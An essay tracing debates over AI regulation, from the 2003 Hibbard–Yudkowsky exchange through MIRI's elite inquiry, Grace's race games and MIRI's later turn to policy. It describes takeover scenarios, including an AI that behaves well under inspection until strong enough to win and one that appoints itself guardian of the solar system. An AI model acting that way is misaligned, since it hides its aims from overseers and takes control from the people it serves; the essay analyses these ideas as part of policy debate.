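Hibbard argued that researchers wouldn't own the results of their ideas. Wealthy organizations would hire them, buy their work or read it in journals, and a government might seize it, as had happened with research on cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and the owners of those computers would choose the AIs' values. A corporation would build an AI that valued profit, and a government would build one that valued political and military power. He thought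 only a strong public movement could force these organizations to protect everyone's interests, by pushing elected governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development. Hibbard compared such regulation to the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

Hibbard was right about who would build the most powerful systems, since large companies now build them on computers that cost billions. He was also closer to public choice theory than Yudkowsky was, because he started from the interests of a few powerful groups. But Stigler would have expected those groups to lobby the new agency successfully. Hibbard counted on the movement to prevent that, and Olson's theory gives reason to doubt that millions of people with a small stake each will organize. Still, such movements do exist, including the consumer and environmental movements that Hibbard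 had in mind as models.

In a thread he titled "SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis", Hibbard said that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. Yudkowsky (2003) replied that it was also dangerous to trust the "good intentions and competence of governments". He didn't raise regulatory capture, and he thought intentions were mostly beside the point, because few people want to destroy the world and the danger was that someone would do it by accident.

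Nobody knew how to give an AI any particular values reliably. A company that tried to build an AI devoted to its own profits would therefore get one that did something else and probably killed everyone. People who fought over an AI's values were, he wrote, only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who did know how to give an AI values could give it a set that fairly represented all of humanity.

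They could also give it a selfish set, which was the possibility that worried Hibbard most. Yudkowsky answered that he found it hard to believe that anyone capable of mastering the art would use it for something "so small and mean", but he offered little evidence for this.

Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard's politics rested on a different picture of AI, which he broke down into six claims:

1. AIs are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals, as other technologies do.
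2. An AI is as powerful as the computers it runs on, and everyone has much the same theory to work with.
3. No AI improves itself rapidly, so there is no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, only a gradual arrival of new forces in society.
4. Anyone can make an AI that does anything, because AI morality is an easy problem with reliable solutions.
5. A government employee can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
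6. Officials can understand the choices that matter, society and the builders disagree about them, and settling that disagreement in society's favor is worth more than the builders' greater competence.

He rejected all six, and wrote that if the sixth was false, there was nothing worth voting on. But his case against regulation covered only the kind of AI that worried him, which could rapidly improve itself. He conceded that if powerful organizations owned programs that had large social effects but lacked this ability, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

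Hibbard replied on May 11 that he had never said most of this, and certainly not that AI safety was easy. On the fifth claim, he pointed out that government employees regulate nuclear power, and that Americans had used democratic politics to stop the building of new plants because they doubted that the plants were safe. An economist who worries about officials' fear of blame might use the same example against him, since the coal plants that ran instead also killed people, but much less visibly. Nuclear power shows that a democracy can stop a technology but is weaker evidence that it can judge one well, though that may not matter to someone who wants AI to stop.

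Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, thought the dispute was about speed. There would be time for regulation and careful peer review if AI improved gradually, but not if one project had a radical insight and its system then improved itself rapidly. In a message of May 26, Hibbard largely accepted this. He agreed that regulation would be no use if machines became superintelligent before the public and the government could react, but he expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the rapid improvement to come years or decades after that.

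Hibbard also answered the objection that regulators would be too stupid to understand AI designs. He noted that the government had employed the physicists of the Manhattan Project, and he called the belief that all its employees were stupid "just an ignorant prejudice". Regulators also wouldn't have to work out whether a design was safe, because the designers would have to convince them. Outlaw projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their computers and staff. Hibbard put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 100 percent.

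But he thought regulation would be "counter-productive" at that stage, when nothing came close to real intelligence. Despite their disagreement, neither man wanted Congress to regulate AI research in 2003.

### One enforceable rule

On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, specific enough to enforce, that would make the arrival of superintelligence safer if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no one who wanted AI regulation had yet met this challenge.

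Hibbard answered three days later, after warning that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation or law enforcement. His rule covered any machine that could learn and perform at least N operations per second. Such a machine had to start out with human happiness as its only goal. Experts on human behavior would train it to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He guessed that N should be about 10¹⁵, high enough to exempt most ordinary programs and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person.

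He then described how to enforce it:

- Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so the government could require a device in every chip above a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit. The chip would stop working if it found itself in a large cluster without an inspection certificate.
- The most powerful chips could go only to certified data centers.
- The police could recruit informers, since an ambitious AI project is hard to keep secret and its members may fall out.
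- Treaties could set up an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

In the strict version of Hibbard's plan, only a government project could build powerful learning machines. In the looser version, private projects could get a license if they accepted inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard expected chips to level off at about 10¹² operations per second. They have since gone far past that, so the chip controls he proposed would now cover ordinary phones, although he said any plan would have to adapt.

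Yudkowsky replied within two hours that an AI whose goal was to see happy faces and hear happy voices could give everyone a drug, or replace humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the inspectors would see nothing wrong, because the AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win.

Hibbard said that a truly intelligent machine would understand what makes people happy in the long run, such as family, food, health and freedom. He wrote that he enjoyed the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. This answer assumes that the machine would come to care about people instead of the signals it had learned to recognize. Yudkowsky doubted that it would care about the difference, though he didn't doubt that it would understand it. Hibbard later revised the proposal so that people's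 agreement would help train the machine's idea of happiness.

The exchange supports the argument from knowledge fairly well. Hibbard meant well and knew far more about AI than almost any legislator, yet the first rule he wrote would have required a dangerous design. The rule was also one man's first attempt, and he expected professionals to improve it.

Yudkowsky's objection applies only to the half of the rule that told builders what to build. Chip controls, licenses and inspectors don't depend on how anyone measures happiness. A government could have used them to forbid all powerful learning machines until somebody knew how to make one safe. Yudkowsky came close to suggesting this when he remarked that, if he were in the habit of trying to pass regulations, he would prohibit the design Hibbard wanted to require. Hibbard retorted that this would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".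 Officials need to know much less to forbid something than to specify how to do it properly, so the argument from knowledge is weaker against a ban. To argue against one, Yudkowsky would have had to rely on his claim that somebody, somewhere, would ignore it.

In the same reply, Yudkowsky made his most general criticism of democratic government. He wrote that Congress is dangerous because it can't understand how little it knows. He also wrote that "Democracy has known bugs", and that with superintelligence those bugs would kill people. He thought politicians who feel backed by the voters' authority aren't humble enough toward nature, which isn't bound by their mandate.

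This resembles Caplan's argument about irrational voters, but the mechanism is different. Caplan argued that voters hold on to false beliefs because being wrong has almost no consequences for them, whereas Yudkowsky expected politicians to be wrong about AI even though they would lose everything as a result.

Hibbard thanked him for being honest and said that people would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. On the web page that collects the debate, he accused the institute of contempt for the general public and compared its members to Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. In May 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take over the world before governments could react. If it didn't, he asked, how would anyone enforce the institute's design without governments?

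Yudkowsky had partly answered this in 2001. He thought a successful Friendly AI would probably become a sort of operating system for the solar system, which would leave people free but stop them from harming each other. The AI, not its programmers, would decide whether to take on this role. He argued that people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it, and that a well-designed AI would have no such tendency.

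Buchanan would have asked whether the comparison was fair. Yudkowsky judged Congress by how its members would really behave, but judged the Friendly AI mostly by how it would behave if its builders succeeded. Those builders were also human, and they were unelected. He treated their fallibility as a serious technical problem, and much of his proposal is about how an AI could correct its programmers' mistakes. But he didn't apply the same skepticism to whether a small private group should attempt the project at all.

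### Raising money or changing the world

Yudkowsky gave his most careful account of strategy in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press collection. He thanks Hanson and Hibbard for their comments in a draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky 2006). He sorts ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money.

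He thought that giving up a technology usually requires a unanimous strategy, and that unanimous strategies are impossible. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades and many people's entire careers. They also look easier than they are, because history books leave out the movements that changed nothing, which far outnumber those that succeeded. He wrote that global political change isn't impossible, but that raising $100 million, though hard, is "vastly easier".

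This comparison leaves out how likely each strategy is to work once it has the money or the votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 1 in 5 chance of raising $100 million and then a 1 in 100 chance of building a safe AI before anyone builds an unsafe one. The local strategy then succeeds 1 time in 500. If a political campaign has a 1 in 50 chance of winning, and a 1 in 5 chance of preventing the disaster if it wins, it succeeds 1 time in 250. The campaign is twice as likely to succeed overall, even though it is ten times less likely to win the votes than the team is to raise the money. Other guesses would reverse the result, though Yudkowsky himself called building the first AI safely a technical challenge of "extreme difficulty".

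Some political goals fall well short of changing the world. Hibbard had mentioned that the US federal budget was about $2.3 trillion. A $100 million grant would have been about one dollar in every 23,000 of that and would have needed one agency's approval.

Yudkowsky also based his choice on what AI would have to be like for each strategy to work. If the first AIs can't do catastrophic damage, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few bad ones, then a majoritarian strategy makes sense. Laws could then help, for example by requiring researchers to publish their safety plans or penalizing those whose AIs caused damage. Some mistakes would get through, but it might be enough for most AIs to be safe.

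The first AI to pass some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself, might quickly become more powerful than everyone else. What happened to humanity would then depend on that one AI. A law that made 99 projects out of 100 safe would not help if the hundredth passed the threshold first. But only one team would have to succeed in building a safe AI, as long as it was first. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely case, so he planned for this scenario.

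He also thought the choice was a good hedge. A plan designed for slow progress would fail catastrophically if AI improved suddenly, while a team that prepared for a sudden jump would lose little if progress was slow, because it "should be possible" to switch to a majoritarian strategy.

The hedge is weaker than it looks, because he had just said that majoritarian strategies take decades. A group that waits to find out whether progress is slow may start its movement twenty years too late. People who wanted to keep majoritarian strategies available therefore had reason to begin some political work early, even if they agreed with him that a sudden jump was more likely.

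### The inquiry into elites

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director, was less sure than Yudkowsky of how AI would develop and more interested in politics. In April 2012 he discussed it with Hibbard in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Hibbard still thought the political problems were harder than the technical ones. He was less worried about an AI that misunderstood human values than about one that understood its rich owners' values perfectly and dominated everyone else for their benefit.

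Muehlhauser said he didn't know which problems were harder. He doubted that an educated public would make wise decisions about something so complicated, but added that experts might do just as badly. He also suggested persuading governments to treat superintelligent machines as weapons of mass destruction, which might make the machines harder to build. But he warned that a government that took superintelligence that seriously might start racing to build it. The argument that government attention could speed up AI doesn't depend on officials being incompetent.

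In 2013, when the institute had become MIRI, Muehlhauser asked on LessWrong whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the creation of human-level AI "just fine" without special efforts. His reasons for concern included the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He also set out an argument for hope, whose basic structure he credited to Carl Shulman without claiming that Shulman endorsed the details:

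1. If people can see advanced AI coming, elites will probably take safety measures. They have taken effective measures against asteroids and spend a great deal on climate change, and their selfish interests favor AI safety more than they favor cutting emissions.
2. People probably will see it coming, since progress in areas such as vision, speech and games has mostly been smooth.
3. The measures will probably work. Leaders can find good experts with simple rules of thumb, such as asking Nobel Prize winners, and early AIs can help to make later ones safe.

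Muehlhauser wasn't persuaded and questioned every step of the argument. He thought that elites often fail to act even with plenty of warning, that there was more than a 10 percent chance of no visible warning, and that the safety measures would be too weak. But his doubts about visible warning were modest. If the chance of it was nearly 90 percent, most of his pessimism had to come from how he expected elites to use it.

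To get evidence on that, MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell researcher, to look at how policymakers had handled comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?*, a summary published that September, lists six features of a comparable past case. The threat arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time, and the world has little experience of it. Dealing with it takes difficult global coordination and much careful work in advance. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to deal with it, and the stakes are global.

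By this standard, climate change turned out to be a poor comparison, although Muehlhauser had listed it among his reasons for concern. Most of the harm was likely to fall on poor people in poor countries, not on policymakers, so a slow response to it is weak evidence of what officials would do to save their own lives. Solar storms did too little damage to be comparable. Their damage to power grids and satellites averaged at most $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

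The financial crisis was the closest match Sinick found. He relied on one book on the crisis, by Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Senior officials had dismissed warnings from another official, Brooksley Born, about excessive borrowing. Some risks weren't any agency's responsibility, so everyone could assume they were somebody else's job. The crisis hurt a very wide range of people, many of them powerful, yet they failed to prevent it. MIRI concluded that this gave "some small reason to be concerned" about how policymakers would manage AI.

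Even that cautious conclusion may be too strong as a verdict on government. Blinder listed seven main causes of the crisis, and only one was lax regulation. Most of the others involved private firms and investors, including reckless mortgage lending, terrible work by the credit rating agencies and pay that rewarded bankers for taking huge risks. People who distrust regulators will say that the industry had captured them, while people who distrust markets will say that the regulators needed more power. The crisis suggests that powerful people in general can miss a large risk, but not that a private AI project would do better than a government one.

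Sinick's other cases were more mixed. Global cooperation eradicated smallpox, but people had lived with the disease for thousands of years before the campaign, so nobody had to prepare for an unfamiliar threat. Governments may have acted surprisingly quickly once scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Sinick had read only the first 100 pages of a book on the subject, though, and thought the case deserved more work. On cyberwarfare, the experts disagreed too much for him to say anything useful.

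MIRI drew no confident conclusion and listed further cases to study, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA research. Choosing more cases would have required care, because crises that officials prevent attract fewer books than crises they don't. The inquiry gave little support to anyone who was sure that governments would fail.

### Officials would die too

The usual public choice argument relies on officials' interests differing from everyone else's. An official who approves a bad subsidy doesn't pay for it. But if an AI kills everyone, it kills the officials and their families too. Yudkowsky (2006) noticed this early, and began *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, his other chapter for the Oxford book, by observing that even "meddling governments" need a world in which to pursue their goals. On this view, self-interest gives officials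 a reason to want safety, and the danger comes from ignorance.

Several people thought this was a reason for optimism. In *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser collected opinions on his question, mostly from people close to MIRI. Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, had said that if Germany had won the war with an atomic bomb, somebody would have profited, but "there's nobody who profits" if an AI runs away and kills everyone. Sinick was optimistic too, despite his findings on the financial crisis, because even people who cared nothing for the distant future would want to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. He was also impressed that only two of the many thousands of nuclear weapons ever built had been used in war, and that assassins killed political leaders much less often than one might expect.

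Paul Christiano, another optimist, expected that people would realize years in advance that human-level AI was coming, and that governments and researchers would then pay more attention to safety. He also thought that controlling AI would get harder in small steps, so people would always have already solved a slightly easier version of the problem with slightly lower stakes. Companies would have a reason to fix badly controlled systems, because such systems would be bad for business. Both arguments depend on gradual progress. In a hard takeoff, there might be no easier version to practice on.

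The economist James Miller explained how selfish leaders could destroy the world even if they understood the danger. In his example, two countries are racing to build a superhuman AI, and each can work slowly and safely or quickly and dangerously. If the winner gains control of everything, each may prefer to hurry, whatever the other does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries in a race each value winning at 100, losing but surviving at 20, and extinction at 0. If both go slowly, the risk of extinction is 10 percent and each is equally likely to win if the world survives, so each has an expected value of 0.9 × 60, or 54. If only one hurries, the risk rises to 20 percent, but that country has a 90 percent chance of winning if the world survives. Its expected value is 73.6, and its rival's is 22.4. If both hurry, the risk is 30 percent, their chances of winning are again equal,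 and each has an expected value of 42. Each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, but when both hurry, both are worse off than if they had gone slowly.

The result depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. If the loser would live well under the winner's AI, making losing worth 80 instead of 20, two countries that both go slowly can each expect 81. A country that hurries while the other goes slowly can expect only 78.4, because the extra risk of extinction now outweighs the better chance of winning. Going slowly is still better if the other country hurries, by 65.6 to 63, so both go slowly without needing a treaty. Self-interest therefore protects people only if leaders fear extinction much more than defeat.

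Of the four George Mason economists, only Hanson appears in the collection, and he thought Miller was too gloomy. In a short reply he called Miller's assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely", but he didn't say why, which Muehlhauser regretted. The pessimists in the collection mostly weren't economists. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, imagined elites scrambling to slow AI down at the last minute, when it would probably be too late. One reader remarked that Google co-founder Sergey Brin, apparently unlike anyone Muehlhauser quoted, had met politicians, and that he had found them thoughtful and well-meaning but busy fighting the other party.

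The closest MIRI's inquiry came to a real test was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American and Soviet leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war. Sinick thought they had made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. Even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1 percent, he wrote, that was evidence against elites handling AI well. An optimist can reply that the leaders did avoid war, possibly because they feared for their own lives. Sinick had looked at the case only briefly and warned readers not to take his guess too seriously.

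MIRI had moved away from such questions by then. In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed their strategy with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky says that civilization wasn't handling the problem and that he didn't expect that to change, so the mission was to "just go do it". He also had little hope of influencing other AI projects. He doubted that MIRI could make a careless project's AI safe by giving the project a set of results when it was about to destroy the world.

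Muehlhauser had switched his own focus from strategy to technical research at the beginning of 2013, for what he said were somewhat different reasons. He thought nobody else would do the technical work, and that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design safe systems. Technical problems also attracted more brilliant people and got a better reception in universities, and other groups, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford, had taken over much of the work on strategy. Muehlhauser also said that year that elites would "probably not" handle AI well, but he didn't give that as a reason for the switch.

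## The case that avoiding policy work was a mistake

MIRI's plan in 2013 was to solve the technical problem itself, because it expected little from governments or other AI projects. By 2022 nobody had solved it, AI was improving quickly, and people in the rationalist community were asking why so few of them had tried to slow AI down. These critics complained that the community judged policy work by a harsher standard than its own research, though they still didn't admire governments.

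### Alexander's reasons for holding back

In August 2022 Scott Alexander published "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" on his blog Astral Codex Ten, answering what he said was the question readers asked him most often about AI safety. Under the heading "The Broader Fossil Fuel Community", he asks readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belong to one community and go to the same parties, and that Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety worked like that. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies trying to make AI more powerful. People worried about safety had helped to start both companies, and later Anthropic.

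Alexander's main reason for not turning against these companies was that a campaign to shame them would do the most harm to those that responded to shame. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies like Facebook, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". Alexander asked, with invented dates, whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044. In his example, if American law held both back, China might get it in 2048. The answer depends heavily on the dates, and he admitted that the real gap might be thirty years, which could be long enough to learn how to make AI safe.

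He also didn't want to lose allies. The companies paid for good safety research, and most AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety. If safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

The post does mention regulatory capture, but as something the community might use. Alexander noted that big drug companies get along well with the Food and Drug Administration because they can afford lawyers and lobbyists that smaller rivals can't. A rule that let only three big companies research advanced AI, and made them do it slowly and carefully, might please both the companies and the people worried about safety. "As a sort-of-libertarian, I hate this," he wrote, but he would go along with it if necessary. Stigler would probably have expected the three companies to welcome the part that shut out their rivals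 and lobby against the part that slowed them down.

Alexander thought China was the biggest obstacle. He wrote that the laws of physics didn't rule out an agreement, but that it sounded really hard. When he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than making a superhuman AI safe. "Okay, fine, you win this one," he wrote. This was a large concession, because the community had worked on the technical problem for about two decades without treating its difficulty as a reason to stop. He also had a low opinion of the policy field. When he asked people in it what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was working on it, or that maybe it was a secret.

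### Grace's double standard

Katja Grace, who had blogged alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias in 2012 and now worked at the research group AI Impacts, built her case on the same comparison. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) begins with a parody of conversations she had heard over the years. Some people propose to design a perfectly good, godlike AI, because the problem is important and they are extremely smart. They give up after fifteen years. When somebody then suggests trying to stop other people from building the dangerous AI, they reply that they may be arrogant but they "aren't delusional", since this would mean coordinating numerous people.

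She had no strong view on whether anyone should carry out any particular plan to slow AI down, but thought the first guess should be "probably", and that people should think for a decent amount of time before dismissing the whole idea. Besides laws or a world treaty, she included researchers refusing to do work they thought might kill everyone, companies publishing less, funders moving their money, and governments restricting the supply of computer chips. She thought people stopped considering the idea because they tended to picture either terrorism or a utopian global agreement.

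After months of discussing this with people, Grace had a long list of their reasons for not trying:

- Only careful companies and countries would slow down, so careless ones would win the race.
- The whole world can't coordinate, and ordinary people and AI professors are too hard to convince.
- It would betray friends at the AI companies.
- A few years of delay would make no difference, or a halt might last forever.
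- Fast progress might be safer, for example because it would be smoother.
- Advanced AI could protect people from other catastrophes.
- Regulators don't know what advanced AI will be like, so they will regulate it badly.

She suspected other motives that people were less willing to defend. Some hoped AI would cure aging in time to save them. Others loved the intellectual problem, or disliked being on the same side as Luddites.

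Her catalog includes the objection that regulators are ignorant. Nobody in it argues that they would act out of self-interest, for example by protecting an AI agency's budget or doing favors for the industry. The nearest thing to public choice is a remark she quotes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because "everyone (politicians, voters, lobbyists, business, etc.)" likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He treats politics as a matter of incentives, but he worries that governments won't regulate AI at all.

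Grace warned that she saw the community through a "one-person window", and people don't always mention a belief they assume everyone shares. So her list can't show that nobody was thinking about capture. But if it had been one of the main objections, somebody would probably have raised it during months of arguments about regulation.

### What ignorant regulators can do

Grace answered the argument that regulators know too little under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". She thought that someone who wants to speed up one particular technology needs to understand it, but that slowing down a broad area of activity takes much less knowledge. Ignorant regulators "do just fine at that everyday", she wrote, usually without meaning to. The chip limits in Hibbard's 2003 proposal would likewise have required less knowledge than the AI design he wanted to require.

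Her evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethical concerns. In the 1970s the Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and the ban lasted until the 2000s. The list also includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organized a moratorium on their own work. Almost nobody clones humans or edits their genes, although countries have never explicitly agreed not to and might become more competitive if they did. A man in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

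Economists who distrust government cite cases like the vaccine ban as evidence of how much harm officials do when they fear blame for visible deaths. Grace doesn't dispute that the caution was excessive, but she uses the case to show that governments can hold back a technology for thirty years, even when it would save lives. People can accept the economists' criticism of overcautious officials and still want those officials in charge of a technology that might kill everyone.

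Grace's list collects cases where restraint worked but doesn't count failed attempts, so it doesn't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Few of the technologies on it offered a decisive advantage over a rival country. Nuclear weapons did, and the great powers built them anyway. Badly aimed rules could also slow careful companies more than careless ones, as Alexander feared. Grace expected only "tentatively" that a clumsy effort would slow dangerous AI overall.

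Grace makes a better point when she says that, in arguments about AI, people treat any force that isn't zero as if it were infinite. They call a regulation worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project, and they count a temporary delay as no delay at all. Yudkowsky came close to this in 2022, in a passage Grace quotes, when he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replied that a year might be worth a lot, because eight billion people would each have another year, some of them would use it to work on safety, and public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly.

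### When to copy a rival

People who object that China or Facebook would race ahead usually assume that everyone gains by building AI first. Grace tested that assumption with a simple game. Two players each own things worth 10 units and decide whether to build a powerful AI, which costs 1 unit. If neither builds one, nothing changes. If either does, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. If they survive and only one built an AI, that player takes the other's 10 units.

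A player who builds alone gives up 1 unit and then has an equal chance of gaining or losing 10, for an average of −1. The other player loses 10 either way. If both build, each gives up 1 and has a 50% chance of losing 10, for an average of −6.

| Your choice | The other player builds | The other player abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Abstain | −10 | 0 |

Each player should therefore do what the other does. If one builds, the other does better by building too, but neither has any reason to build first.

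The result depends on the chance of disaster, p. Under Grace's rules, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, and building when the other player also builds is worth −1 − 10p. A player should always build if p is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. Between the two, it is best to do whatever the other player does. Grace reports that in surveys, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 percent, which would make this an ordinary arms race.

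But she invented these payoffs, and they make extinction no worse than being conquered. If extinction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building alone would be worth 9 − 110p, and the range in which players should copy each other would start at about 8 percent.

The peaceful outcome also requires a lot of trust. With Grace's original payoffs and a 50 percent chance of disaster, a player who sees more than a 1 in 5 chance that the other will build does better by building too. A friendly speech is unlikely to make a government 80 percent sure of a rival's restraint, so it would want inspections or some other way to check. Grace concluded only that it is "very non-obvious" that the world is in an arms race, and the game supports that.

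In a more complicated model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. Grace chose numbers that seem to favor racing. An AI built without enough safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts no effort into safety, and a side that puts all its effort into safety cannot finish first. The best choice is still to put all effort into safety, because the opponent will win and this work gets it halfway to a safe AI. Grace says her models are flawed in many ways, but thinks they are better than the intuitions people usually rely on.

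Some coordination doesn't need a treaty. Grace points out that the whole world avoids eating sand, because eating it isn't in anyone's interest and nearly everyone knows that. If AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, spreading good information might achieve much of the coordination needed. Information helps least where the danger is real but uncertain and the builders are optimists.

### Yudkowsky turns to law

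In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it, because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME on March 29, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would track every advanced chip sold and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data center, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

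This came from the man who had written in 2001 that there was no "we" who could decide to give up AI. But in a note he added two days later, he wrote that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die. He called the policy a "last resort" and had spent twenty years trying to have other options. The article does mention one "tiny flash of hope". Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they said that maybe nobody should build such an AI.

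Three years later, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) explained how the proposal fits with his politics. He was writing after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argued that attacks like this are wrong and also useless, because other people and companies would carry on with the work.

He keeps a good deal of his libertarianism. The essay opens with a line he read as a child, from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke, about all taxes resting on a gun to somebody's head. He still counts himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", after the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, and says it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that a treaty doesn't involve force. He now puts more weight on the kind of force. People can avoid punishment by learning the law and obeying it, as they can avoid jail by paying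 their taxes, but they have no such way to avoid violence from a mob or a lone attacker. He adds that laws can still be unjust, but people can at least live with rules they can predict.

His case for a treaty depends on how far away the victims are:

1. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, the matter is normally between them and the company.
2. If it might kill people standing nearby, as cigarette smoke can, cities and countries can try different laws, and people can choose where to live.
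3. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, countries have to negotiate a treaty.

Superintelligence belongs in the third group, since one running in a data center in Iceland could kill people everywhere. Economists would recognize this as an argument about market failure, because the people at risk aren't parties to the transaction. The argument explains why a city or a single country can't solve the problem, but not why the governments that sign a treaty would write or enforce it well. One reader objected that states also use force unpredictably, for instance when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

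Yudkowsky's best evidence that a treaty could work is the effort to limit nuclear weapons. He writes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a tyrannical world government could keep every country from getting them. Countries greatly slowed their spread without one, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on this although they hated each other. In 2001 he had made the opposite point, suggesting that anyone who believed in a worldwide ban on AI should try banning nuclear weapons first. Both arguments are defensible, because no one has banned nuclear weapons but most countries still don't have them. The two arguments show how much his standard for success had changed, although slowing the spread would not be enough with AI, because a ban would fail if even one country built it.

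The essay also describes some politicians who were proposing a national ban on new data centers until the country had sensible regulations, and who asked Yudkowsky for his opinion. He told them that an AI in a data center abroad could take people's jobs, or kill them, just as easily. They later added a provision against exporting data center chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words had "plausibly" had any effect, and wrote that politicians are sometimes a lot more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe a few decades earlier.

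This is one story about a proposal, and Yudkowsky limits the remark to "some real-life cases". He rarely says directly where his low expectations of politicians came from, and he doesn't mention economists. He credits the politicians with listening and understanding, which he had thought Congress couldn't do.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had mostly given up on its own technical plan before it took up policy. In December 2020 it announced that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and it spent the next two years looking for a better idea. In 2023 it chose policy, communications and research as its three goals, and its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in a January 2024 strategy update. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build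 an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

The update gives two reasons. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 and its predecessor were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It also had more hope of persuading people. The TIME article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the public and policymakers responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected. Hundreds of AI scientists, along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum in the US Senate by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was, while senators and their staff took notes.

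Even so, the update says that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knows of seems even less likely to succeed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise says the institute is more hopeful about agreements between governments only "relatively speaking".

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the choice in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought MIRI was better at research than at politics and should work on the technical side of regulation, such as safety standards. She also thought influencing the companies' decision-makers was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

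Others in the community thought MIRI had gone too far. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a post responding to its plans, says there is almost no chance that humanity will give up the prize of strong AI, and suggests slowing progress while working hard on safety. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a significant effort to restrain AI but rejects the view that safety researchers should all but give up on technical progress and campaign for restraint instead. A 2026 post, *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, favors slowing progress over stopping it. By then, even critics of a halt mostly agreed that somebody should work on policy.

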